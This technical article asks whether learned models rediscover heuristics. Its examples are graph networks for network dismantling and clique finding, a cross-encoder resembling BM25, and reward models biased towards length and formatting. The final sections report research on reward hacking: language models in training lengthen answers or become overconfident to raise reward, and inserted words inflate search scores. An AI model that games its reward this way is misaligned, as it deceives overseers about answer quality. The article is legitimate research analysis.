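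Grassia and colleagues tried single-feature versions of GDM on a metabolic network, a food web and a network of US airports. The results also have two possible explanations. The models might use a node's neighbours, or their output might rise with degree over some ranges and fall over others.

Comparing matched nodes can distinguish the two explanations. When degree is the only input, any two nodes of equal degree match, so pairs are easy to find. A random network with 1,000 nodes and an average degree of 4 has about 70,000 of them. If the model gives the two nodes in these pairs different scores, it uses their neighbours.

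To measure how much the neighbours contribute to performance, the analyst can train a second model that is identical but has no message passing. *Disentangling multispecific antibody function with graph neural networks* (2026) describes such a baseline, which has the same node features and final layers as the graph network but updates each node's vector without information from other nodes. A degree-only GDM built this way could still learn to score degree 2 above degree 3. If the version with message passing consistently outperformed it over several training runs, message passing would be the likely reason.

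### The rewiring test

In their largest intervention, Grassia and colleagues generated 1,000 rewired versions of each test network, in which every node kept its number of links but was linked to nodes at random. GDM dismantled the original Moreno crime network in about 35 removals. After the same number of removals, the largest component of the rewired versions was still at about 95%. Performance fell severely on every network they tested. Grassia and colleagues took this as confirmation that GDM had learned correlations among the node features, which the rewiring destroys.

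But the rewired networks may simply be harder to dismantle. On the eight-node network, replacing the links A–B and F–G with A–F and B–G leaves every degree unchanged. The table shows the effect on the dismantling AUC, with ties broken alphabetically.

| Removal order | Original network | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.219 | 0.250 |
| Degree | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| Degree minus 1.5 × clustering | 0.266 | 0.313 |

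Even the best order does worse after the swap, so a drop in performance doesn't necessarily mean that a method has lost something it relied on. The formula in the last row also does worse, although it involves no training and ignores the neighbours' features. A drop under rewiring therefore cannot distinguish claim (c) from a fixed weighted sum. Degree alone does better than before and now matches the formula.

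The swap also lowers the k-core numbers of A, B, C and D from 3 to 2, raises those of E and F from 1 to 2, and lowers D's clustering from 0.5 to 0.33. Rewiring a network and recomputing its features therefore changes the task, the nodes' own features and their surroundings at once.

There is good evidence that larger networks also become harder to dismantle when they lose their communities. *Empirical determination of the optimum attack for fragmentation of modular networks* (2018) tried every possible way to remove five nodes from two 100-node networks, about 75 million ways for each. The networks differed in modularity, which measures how much more often links fall within communities than chance would predict. The best attack, which no learned or other method could beat with five removals, left 39 connected nodes in the network with modularity 0.759 and 21 in the one with modularity 0.808.

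*Dismantling efficiency and network fractality* (Im and Kahng, 2018) tested two non-learning solvers, BPD and Collective Influence, on model networks of about 20,000 nodes. Each network was a tree with extra links, either between nearby nodes or between nodes at any distance. Both solvers had to remove more nodes when the extra links could span any distance. BPD did better throughout, but in one family of networks its lead was much larger when the extra links were local. Rewiring can therefore remove much of a strong method's advantage even if the method has learned nothing.

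A simple rule based on communities shows a similar pattern. Musciotto and Miccichè (2022), in *Exploring the landscape of community-based dismantling strategies*, removed the nodes with the most links to other communities. Dismantling 20 networks of film actors this way took, on average, about 35% as many removals as sorting by degree, compared with about 90% on random networks without real communities. If GDM also finds nodes that bridge communities, rewiring should reduce its advantage in the same way.

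The results for the original Moreno network fit this explanation. With GDM's AUC set to 100, Grassia and colleagues report 106 for Generalized Network Dismantling (GND), a non-learning method that tries to break a network apart by removing as little as possible. Adaptive degree scored 191 and static degree 219. The original network therefore has some structure that both GDM and GND can use and that counting links misses. Rewiring probably destroys much of that structure, which would make GND worse too, but Grassia and colleagues show results on the rewired networks only for GDM.

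A comparison in their published article helps a little. On synthetic networks, the best method was Min-Sum, a non-learning solver, with an AUC 6% lower than GDM's. Some of these networks came from the configuration model, which uses the same kind of random linking as the rewiring test. If GDM is also within a few per cent of a strong solver on the rewired networks, most of its drop comes from the difficulty of those networks. But the 6% also covers two other kinds of synthetic network, and none of the synthetic networks were rewired versions of real ones.

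A proper version of the test would run GDM, a strong solver and a plain degree ranking on both the original and the rewired networks. The solver can be a non-learning method, since Yang and colleagues found that learned methods do not consistently beat non-learning ones. The table gives two invented outcomes.

| Dismantling AUC | Original | Rewired, outcome 1 | Rewired, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
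| Strong solver | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Degree | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

In outcome 1, the model remains about as good as the solver, so the network has become harder and there is little left for any method to find. In outcome 2, the model does worse than degree, which would be much stronger evidence that it relies on patterns from the original networks and that doing so hurts its performance when they are absent. Neither outcome would show whether those patterns are in a node's own features or in its surroundings.

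Another analysis by Grassia and colleagues needs the same kind of control. They counted articulation points, nodes whose removal splits a component, as GDM dismantled each network. On most networks the number rose at first, and many of the new articulation points were nodes that GDM later removed. They conclude that GDM has learned a long-term strategy of creating articulation points and then removing the most damaging ones. They may be right, but removing nodes in almost any order tends to create articulation points. Repeating the count with nodes removed in degree order, and again with a strong solver, would show whether GDM's pattern is unusual.

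### Changing one thing at a time

In a cleaner experiment, the analyst changes only the model's inputs and uses the new scores to dismantle the original network. Because the task stays the same, a worse AUC cannot be due to a network that is harder to dismantle.

| Change | What stays the same | What an effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rewire the links but keep the old features | Each node's own features | The score depends on the surroundings |
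| Shuffle whole feature rows among the nodes | The links | The score depends on the features of the node or its neighbours |
| Shuffle one feature | The links and the other features | The score depends on that feature |
| Remove one feature and retrain | The links and the other features | The other inputs cannot fully replace it |
| Replace all features with constants and retrain | The links | The features provide something that the model cannot get from the links alone |

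**Rewiring the links while keeping the old features** works like a matched-node test on every node at once. A model that uses only a node's own features would give the same scores however the links changed. The rank correlation between the old and new scores shows how much a node's surroundings affect the ranking, and the change in AUC shows how much they help. An extreme version removes all the links, so no node receives messages from others.

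**Shuffling feature rows** does the opposite, but it changes a node's own features and its neighbours' features together, so it can't separate their effects. To isolate the effect of the neighbours' features, the analyst can keep one node's row in place, shuffle all the others and record how much that node's score changes. Repeating this for many nodes, with several shuffles each, gives an average effect.

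Shuffling a feature and removing it before retraining can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model uses it. If degree and k-core number are nearly interchangeable and a model gives them equal weight, shuffling either one changes the scores, which shows that the model uses both. But a model retrained without one of them can rely on the other and may perform just as well. A small drop in performance after retraining therefore shows that the feature is replaceable, which can be true even if the original model used it. The comparison should cover several training runs.

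**Constant features** are a useful test only if the model can learn from identical inputs, and Tian and colleagues found that standard graph attention cannot. A version of GDM with constant features and its usual layers would therefore give every node the same score, and the software's tie-breaking would decide the order. Grassia and colleagues nevertheless describe the performance of graph networks without informative features as worse but "still interesting", though they give no figures and may have had a different type of layer in mind. Anyone who tries this with GDM should first replace its attention layers with ones that add up the messages.

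### Inputs unlike the training data

Handcrafted features describe the links, so changing one without the other creates contradictions. After a shuffle, a hub with 50 links might have a recorded degree of 1. GDM's training data contained no such node, so the model's output for that hub is weak evidence of how it processes ordinary nodes. Performance might drop sharply because the inputs conflict, even if the model normally makes little use of the changed feature.

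GDM was trained on 25-node networks in which no node had more than 24 links, so large networks fall outside its training data even before anyone changes them. Testing the interventions on both small and large networks would show whether size affects the result.

Several precautions make an intervention less artificial:

- Exchange feature rows only between nodes of equal degree. The recorded degrees then still match the links.
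- Start with a small change, such as rewiring 1% of the links, and increase it in steps. An effect that appears early and grows smoothly is less likely to come from strange inputs than one that appears suddenly at the end.
- Compare the altered feature rows with those in the training networks, and report separately on nodes that fall outside the usual range.
- Keep the rewired networks realistic. The link swaps that Tian and colleagues used to diversify their training networks could also vary community structure gradually in a test.

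Retraining on the altered data avoids the problem, because the model then learns from the kind of input it will receive in the test. However, retraining shows what information a model of that type needs to perform well, rather than what the original model uses.

### Separating features from graph structure

In the largest recent study of this kind, *No Metric to Rule Them All*, Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) retrained models on altered data. They used 13 popular collections of graphs, in which the task is to classify whole graphs such as molecules or online discussions, and made up to five altered versions of each collection. One version had no links, one had every possible link and one had random links. The other two replaced the features with random ones or with a unique label for each node. For each version, they tuned three standard types of graph neural network and ran the best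 one 100 times.

If both the links and the features matter, the original version should beat all the altered ones. This happened for only 3 of the 13 collections. In five others, the original did not reliably beat the versions that altered only the links, or those that altered only the features. On DD, a collection of protein structures, the networks did better with random links than with the real ones, and on Enzymes they did better with no links at all.

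A graph neural network can thus perform well on a graph task without benefiting from the graph. It may still use the links, and Coupette and colleagues cite earlier work in which graph networks used them even when ignoring them would have improved the results. Such a model would pass the matched-node test even though using the links made its results worse. This is another reason to check which of two matched nodes gets the higher score, and whether using their surroundings improves the AUC.

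How much structure adds also depends on the data. *Bringing Graphs to the Table* (2025) tests a method for classifying nodes with and without inputs that describe each node's position in the graph. These inputs raised accuracy from 63.1% to 73.1% on "brazil", one of three airline networks, but changed it by less than one percentage point on seven other datasets. The version without them still uses some structure, because its remaining inputs contain information from up to four links away.

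The choice of baseline also affects the result. *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help* (2025) compares a graph neural network with two linear models that use only the features, and attributes any difference in performance to graph structure. But the graph network can also combine features non-linearly, so the difference may mix claims (b) and (c). The antibody study's baseline avoids this problem because it is also a neural network and differs only in lacking message passing. The graph convolutional study also runs a complementary test, which replaces the features with random noise and keeps the links. If the model still performs well, the links are enough for the task.

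Features and structure are harder to separate in network dismantling than in most of these studies. A molecule's atoms have chemical properties that the links alone do not reveal, whereas degree, k-core number and clustering are all computed from the links. A model retrained without one of these features might recover it through message passing, and a model without message passing still receives information about the graph through its features. Comparing models with and without message passing can therefore measure only what message passing adds to a particular list of features.

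The antibody study's second baseline also has no message passing, but it receives a label for the antibody's overall format, which tests whether a summary of the structure is enough. The equivalent for GDM would be a model without message passing that receives each node's four features and their averages over the node's neighbours. If this model performed as well as GDM, the averages would be an adequate substitute for GDM's message passing.

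## Models that were never given the features

A model without handcrafted input features can still produce the ranking that a handwritten heuristic would give. MIND starts every node with the same values, and a neural search engine takes raw text as input. Neither is given features to re-rank, so if its ranking agrees with a heuristic, the model has computed something like that heuristic itself.

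Disagreement with known measures is harder to interpret when a model was never given handcrafted features. GDM has four input features, so the analyst knows which ones to combine. A model that starts from the bare links could match any of dozens of known measures, and a low correlation with four of them leaves the rest untested. Claim (c), that the scores depend on something outside an item's own features, is true by default because the items have no features. The analyst still has to test whether the ranking differs from every known heuristic, because removing the handcrafted inputs does not guarantee that it does.

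### How message passing produces degree

Message passing can compute a node's degree even when every node starts with the same value. In the simplest case, which Tian and colleagues give in an appendix, every node starts at 1 and replaces its value with the sum of its neighbours' values. A node with d neighbours then has the value d. MIND can carry these values unchanged through the later rounds.

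The same appendix sketches how MIND could approximate the Fiedler vector, a standard tool for cutting a network in two. The vector gives each node a number whose sign shows which side of the cut the node belongs to. The calculation has three steps:

1. Start every node at 1.
2. In each round, halve the node's value, then add each neighbour's value divided by 2√(d₁d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the degrees of the two nodes. The values approach a multiple of the square root of degree, and the part that fades most slowly is the Fiedler vector.
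3. Subtract the part proportional to the square root of degree.

On the eight-node network, six rounds of this calculation (the number MIND uses) give −0.09 for A, B and C, −0.07 for D, 0.03 for E, 0.12 for F, 0.18 for G and 0.14 for H. The values are negative for the fully linked group and positive for the tail, and they are nearly proportional to the exact Fiedler vector. Six rounds would give a much poorer approximation in a network hundreds of links across.

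This argument concerns what MIND could compute, and training may have taught it something else. But it suggests that MIND's correlation with GDM's features may be only 0.349 because MIND partly follows a known heuristic that is not on GDM's list, such as removing the nodes on the border between the two sides of a Fiedler cut. Correlating MIND's removal order with that rule's order would test this.

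### A clique-finding network that ranks by degree

The most direct evidence of rediscovery comes from the maximum clique problem, finding the largest group of nodes that all link to one another. In the eight-node network, that group is A, B, C and D. In *Learning to Rank*, Shoham, Haber and colleagues (2026) took an existing graph neural network for this problem and removed degree and the other handcrafted features from its inputs. They trained it without labels, using a loss that rewards high scores for linked pairs of nodes and penalises high scores for unlinked pairs.

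Each synthetic test graph is a random graph in which any two nodes are linked with probability 1/2, with a clique then added among k of the nodes. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, degrees average about 500, with a standard deviation of 16. Joining a clique of 50 gives a node about 25 extra links, which makes it stand out somewhat. Joining a clique of 20 adds only about 10.

Shoham and colleagues defined three levels of difficulty by how well node degree identifies the clique. In easy graphs (k of at least 62 for 1,000 nodes), choosing the nodes with the most links finds the clique at least 90% of the time. In medium graphs (k from 36 to 61), that method falls below 90%, but repeatedly removing the node with the fewest remaining links still reaches it. In hard graphs (k from 20 to 35), neither method reaches 90%.

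To find out what the network had learned, they projected the vectors it computed for the nodes onto their first principal component, which typically explained over 95% of the variance. They calculated Spearman's correlation between this projection and degree at each layer. The last two columns of the table show the size of the clique found, as a share of the largest clique, for two ways of turning scores into a clique.

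| Graphs | First layer and degree | Fourth layer and degree | Take the top scores | Remove the lowest score repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Medium | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Hard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| YouTube | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Orkut | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| COLLAB | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
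| Twitter | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Facebook | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

In the test on GDM, Tian and colleagues used principal components to project the input features, so their heuristic ranking did not depend on GDM. Shoham and colleagues instead projected the network's own internal vectors, so their component describes the network, and degree serves as the heuristic. A projection of internal vectors can still mislead, because a network could base its decisions on the remaining 5% of the variance.

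Shoham and colleagues therefore also compared the component with the network's output scores. The correlation was 1.00 on all three kinds of synthetic graph and at least 0.98 on the real ones. On the synthetic graphs, then, the output must rank the nodes almost exactly by degree. On the real networks, the output could differ more from degree. For Twitter, the correlation was 0.99 between output and component and 0.88 between component and degree, so the correlation between output and degree must be between about 0.80 and 0.94.

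Whether training produced this ranking is less clear. In the network's basic step, each node splits its value equally among its neighbours, and its new value is half its old value plus half of what it receives. If all nodes start with the same value, repeating this step on a connected graph makes them converge to values proportional to degree. On the eight-node network, they approach 1.6 for D, 1.2 for A, B and C, 0.8 for E, F and G, and 0.4 for H. In a random graph of 1,000 nodes with half of all pairs linked, the values correlate with degree at more than 0.99 after one step.

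Two of Shoham and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. The alignment with degree appeared after one layer, and a one-layer network performed about as well as the four-layer one. The choice of training graphs also hardly affected the results. The full network uses differences between the outcomes of different numbers of steps, so this calculation can't substitute for testing an untrained copy of the network. But their tables include no untrained control, so the network's apparent learning of degree may be partly due to its structure.

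#### The decoder that followed

Knowing that the scores behaved like degree, Shoham and colleagues changed how they turned scores into a clique. They repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring node and rescored the remaining graph until only a clique was left, whereas the usual method takes the highest-scoring nodes. A hub with many links outside the clique may score high at first, but it loses this advantage as those neighbours are removed. The average share of the clique found rose from 0.55 to 0.99 on medium graphs and from 0.81 to 0.96 on the six collections of real networks, but did not improve on hard graphs.

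The improvement resembles the gain from replacing static degree with adaptive degree in dismantling. As with adaptive degree, it takes more computation because each removal requires new scores. Runs took 25 seconds on average and up to 90 seconds.

On the synthetic graphs, the neural network shows no sign of adding anything to degree. It succeeds and fails at the same levels of difficulty as degree did in earlier work by Shoham and colleagues. The real networks are a better place to look for a contribution. On the Facebook networks, 26% of clique members start in the lowest quarter of the component's ranking, yet the removal method still finds cliques of nearly the maximum size. Running the same removal method with plain degree there would show how much of that success requires a neural network.

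The degree-like ranking also worked on sparse principal component analysis, which aims to find a few variables that vary together among many that do not. Here, the equivalent of a node's degree is the sum of a variable's row in the covariance matrix. The network trained on cliques, with the removal method, matched the best existing method for problems of medium difficulty, and a network trained on sparse principal component analysis could find cliques. Row sums therefore seem to explain both results, whether the network's use of them came from training or from its structure.

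### A search model that resembles BM25

Search engines have their own well-known heuristic. BM25 scores a document by adding up a contribution from each word t in the query:

IDF(t) × TF × (k₁ + 1) / (TF + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L)).

TF is the number of times the word appears in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. IDF is larger for words that few documents contain, so "Quebec" counts for more than "city". The constant k₁ controls how quickly additional appearances stop raising the score, and b controls how strongly the formula penalises long documents. With k₁ = 0.5 and b = 0.9, a word that appears once in a document of average length contributes 1 × IDF. This rises to 1.36 × IDF if the word appears five times, and falls to 0.77 × IDF if it appears once in a document twice as long.

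A cross-encoder is a neural network that reads a query and a document together and scores the document's relevance. It isn't given word counts or IDF values as inputs. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) tested whether a twelve-layer cross-encoder trained on web searches computes similar quantities itself. They later published a revised version as *Pathway to Relevance* (2025).

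The researchers made pairs of documents that differed in one respect, such as an extra "Quebec" at the end. They then copied internal values from the model's run on one document into its run on the other and recorded which copies changed the score. They found 13 attention heads, small units that move information between words, that respond to matches between query and document. The heads respond to words with similar meanings as well as identical ones, which ordinary BM25 cannot do. As a word is repeated, their response rises steeply at first and then levels off.

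The network also stores a value for each word, and these values correlate with IDF at −0.71. When Lu and colleagues edited the value for one word, the scores of documents containing that word mostly changed in the direction BM25 would predict. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows the network uses the value.

The evidence on document length is weaker. As irrelevant sentences make a document longer, the matching heads' attention rises according to the first version of the study but falls according to the published one.

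Lu and colleagues then built a formula from these parts. For each query word, it uses the stored rarity value, the combined output of the matching heads, and the product of the two. They fitted its weights to the cross-encoder's scores separately for each query length, and tested it on held-out data from 12 collections. The table gives medians. NDCG@10 measures how close the relevant documents are to the top of a ranking, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

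| | Pearson correlation with the cross-encoder | Spearman correlation with the cross-encoder | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | – | – | 0.50 |
| Rebuilt formula | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary BM25 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Random features | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

A Pearson correlation of 0.84 means that the formula accounts for about 71% of the variance in the scores. The formula's inputs are values from inside the cross-encoder, so it is not a surrogate in the sense used for GDM. Its close fit shows that the network combines its own measures of matching and rarity in roughly the way BM25 combines word counts and IDF. The row for ordinary BM25 gives the comparison with a true heuristic ranking, and the agreement there is only moderate.

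The correlation with BM25 in this test may be low partly because Lu and colleagues used only the ten documents that BM25 ranked highest for each query. These documents have similar BM25 scores, which tends to lower the correlation between BM25 and anything else. However, on an earlier set of web searches the correlation with BM25 was also only 0.42, compared with 0.82 for the rebuilt formula.

The network has therefore learned a computation similar in form to BM25, but it does not reproduce BM25's ranking. Much of the difference probably comes from matching by meaning, which extends the BM25 formula. The last column offers no evidence that this extension improved the results on these collections, since ordinary BM25 did as well as the cross-encoder. Lu and colleagues also note that they studied only one model and that other word-matching formulas have the same components, so the resemblance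 may not be specific to BM25.

### Length in early reward models

Researchers usually treat a reward model's agreement with a simple feature, such as length, as a defect. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. The reward model learns from pairs of answers, with the preferred answer in each pair chosen by people, by votes or by another model. Its input is the text, with no separate feature for length.

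In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that length still dominated the reward models they trained on three sets of preferences, covering web questions, technical questions and dialogue. The win rates in the table show how often other language models preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| | Web questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
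| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight original answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

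The first two rows show that the reward models exaggerated a weak link between length and preference. In the web questions, the longer answer was preferred only slightly more than half the time, but the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced this to a small set of easy training examples in which length predicted the preference well, and found that the reward models had learned little on most other examples.

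Training on length alone gave about the same win rates as training on the learned reward. This may be because the language models acting as judges also preferred long answers. The last row counts against this explanation, because choosing the longest of eight answers helped much less on web questions and dialogue. On web questions, the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the answers from training on length averaged 118 and won more often.

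"Length alone" is also a slight overstatement, because the reward peaked at a target length and the training penalised answers that differed greatly from the starting model's style. Without that penalty, the win rates fell to 53%, 58% and 51%.

When Singhal and colleagues balanced the pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation with length dropped to about −0.1 on web and technical questions but stayed at 0.62 on dialogue. Accuracy at predicting preferences fell by seven to nine percentage points in all three settings. Balancing also discarded training data, so the missing length signal may not explain all of this loss.

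### Length in newer reward models

These were small models from 2023, and developers have since trained reward models on data selected to avoid a preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested one older reward model and four newer ones, and varied the length of a correct answer while keeping it correct. Each school mathematics question had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words and a long version of the same correct answer of about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

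| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model could not tell right from wrong when the answers had similar lengths, and did well only when the correct one was longer. The newer models had the opposite problem, and rejected a correct answer more often when it was made longer. Some of those rejections may be justified, since a language model wrote the longer versions and could have added mistakes to the explanations.

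On a general benchmark, the reward from Skywork-Llama-8B has a Spearman correlation of 0.267 with answer length, but in the mathematics test the same model gives higher rewards to short correct answers. Both results can be true because the benchmark's longer answers may be better on average, or may belong to questions that tend to receive higher scores. The benchmark correlation combines any such differences with the effect of length itself, whereas the mathematics test changes length and keeps the question and the result the same.

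Comparing answers to the same question removes some of the confusion. Fein and colleagues did this with 64 answers per question, and the correlation between reward and length averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. In an earlier study that also compared answers to the same question, Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. The two studies used different questions and different models to write the answers, but the decrease is large.

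*PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training set, also reports how reward relates to answer length, using 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The correlation across all prompts was 0.31, which may partly reflect differences between easy and difficult prompts. The longest answer had the highest score for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This second result is easier to interpret because it compares only answers to the same prompt.

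Fein and colleagues also found and removed the direction in each model's internal vectors that separates long correct answers from short ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on long correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with almost no change on short ones. DeBERTa's accuracy on long answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which suggests that its apparent skill came entirely from length.

### Format and style

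Length is only one feature that a reward model might learn from text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several others, including the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and markers for bold type, and the share of an answer's words that also appear in the question. A program can compute each of these for any answer, so the surrogates described earlier could use them as inputs to show how much of a reward model's ranking they reproduce together.

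Language models also act as judges, comparing two answers directly. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the measured bias towards longer answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges tested and below 0.005 for 17 of them. That result comes from one set of questions, one set of instructions and one definition of length bias, and the study warns against generalising from it.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a much larger effect from formatting in a study of five judges. It measured a style bias of between 0.10 and 0.76, mostly in favour of text with headings, lists and other markdown over plain prose. The bias from the order of the two answers was at most 0.04. The scales in the two studies may not be comparable, but together they show that a low figure for length does not imply a low figure for formatting.

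Some stylistic features are too subtle to count. To estimate how much an answer resembled a language model's own writing, Fein and colleagues measured how predictable the answer was to that model compared with a panel of others. They did this for ten language models and 4,800 answers. The correlation between reward and resemblance averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. The newer reward models were no better than the older one. Ranking chatbots with such a reward model could therefore favour some for their style.

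### When agreement is a fault

The same kind of agreement looks like insight in the clique network but like a defect in a reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that helps separate the two. Given a list of features and a set of questions and answers, a feature is spurious if the expected true quality does not depend on it among answers to the same question that match on all the other features. Otherwise, the feature is relevant.

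Degree is relevant in the easy and medium clique graphs because clique members have more links, so a network that ignored degree there would do worse. Length is spurious in the mathematics test if the long and short versions are equally correct and only correctness matters. Whether length is spurious in open-ended questions is less clear, because a longer answer may contain more information.

Whether a feature is relevant or spurious also depends on the other features in the list. If longer answers are better only because they contain more correct facts, length is relevant in a list that leaves out the number of facts and spurious in one that includes it. The classification also depends on the data, since a feature can predict quality in one collection of answers and not in another. Applying the definition requires an independent measure of quality, which preference data alone cannot supply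 because length may have swayed the people who expressed the preferences.

A relevant feature can still cause errors if the model relies on it too much. The best check is to test the model on cases where the feature is misleading, such as bridge nodes with few links and well-connected nodes inside tight groups for a dismantling model, or irrelevant documents that repeat the query for a search model. If the model departs from the feature mainly in these cases, it has learned when the feature is unreliable, but if it repeats the feature's known mistakes, it has learned only to follow the feature.

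How people use the scores also matters. Ranking the nodes of an existing network does not change their degrees, so a relationship between degree and importance survives the ranking. A language model in training will change the length of its answers if that raises the reward, whether or not the answers improve. Search is an intermediate case, because website owners can add popular search terms to their pages. Finding BM25's ingredients inside a cross-encoder helped Lu and colleagues identify a weakness of this kind. They found 17,537 cases in which inserting an offensive word into a document substantially raised its score. When they lowered that word's stored rarity value, the cross-encoder ranked the clean document higher in 80% of these cases.

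Suppressing one simple feature may push a model towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with one of the newer reward models and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token of the answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions but not on multiple-choice questions. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

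A low correlation with length after such a correction is therefore weak evidence that the model now responds to quality. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another spurious feature and an overcorrection can all give identical results on a fixed set of test answers, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. Distinguishing these outcomes requires new answers from a language model trained on the corrected reward, and measurements of several features besides the one corrected. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to distinguish the three.
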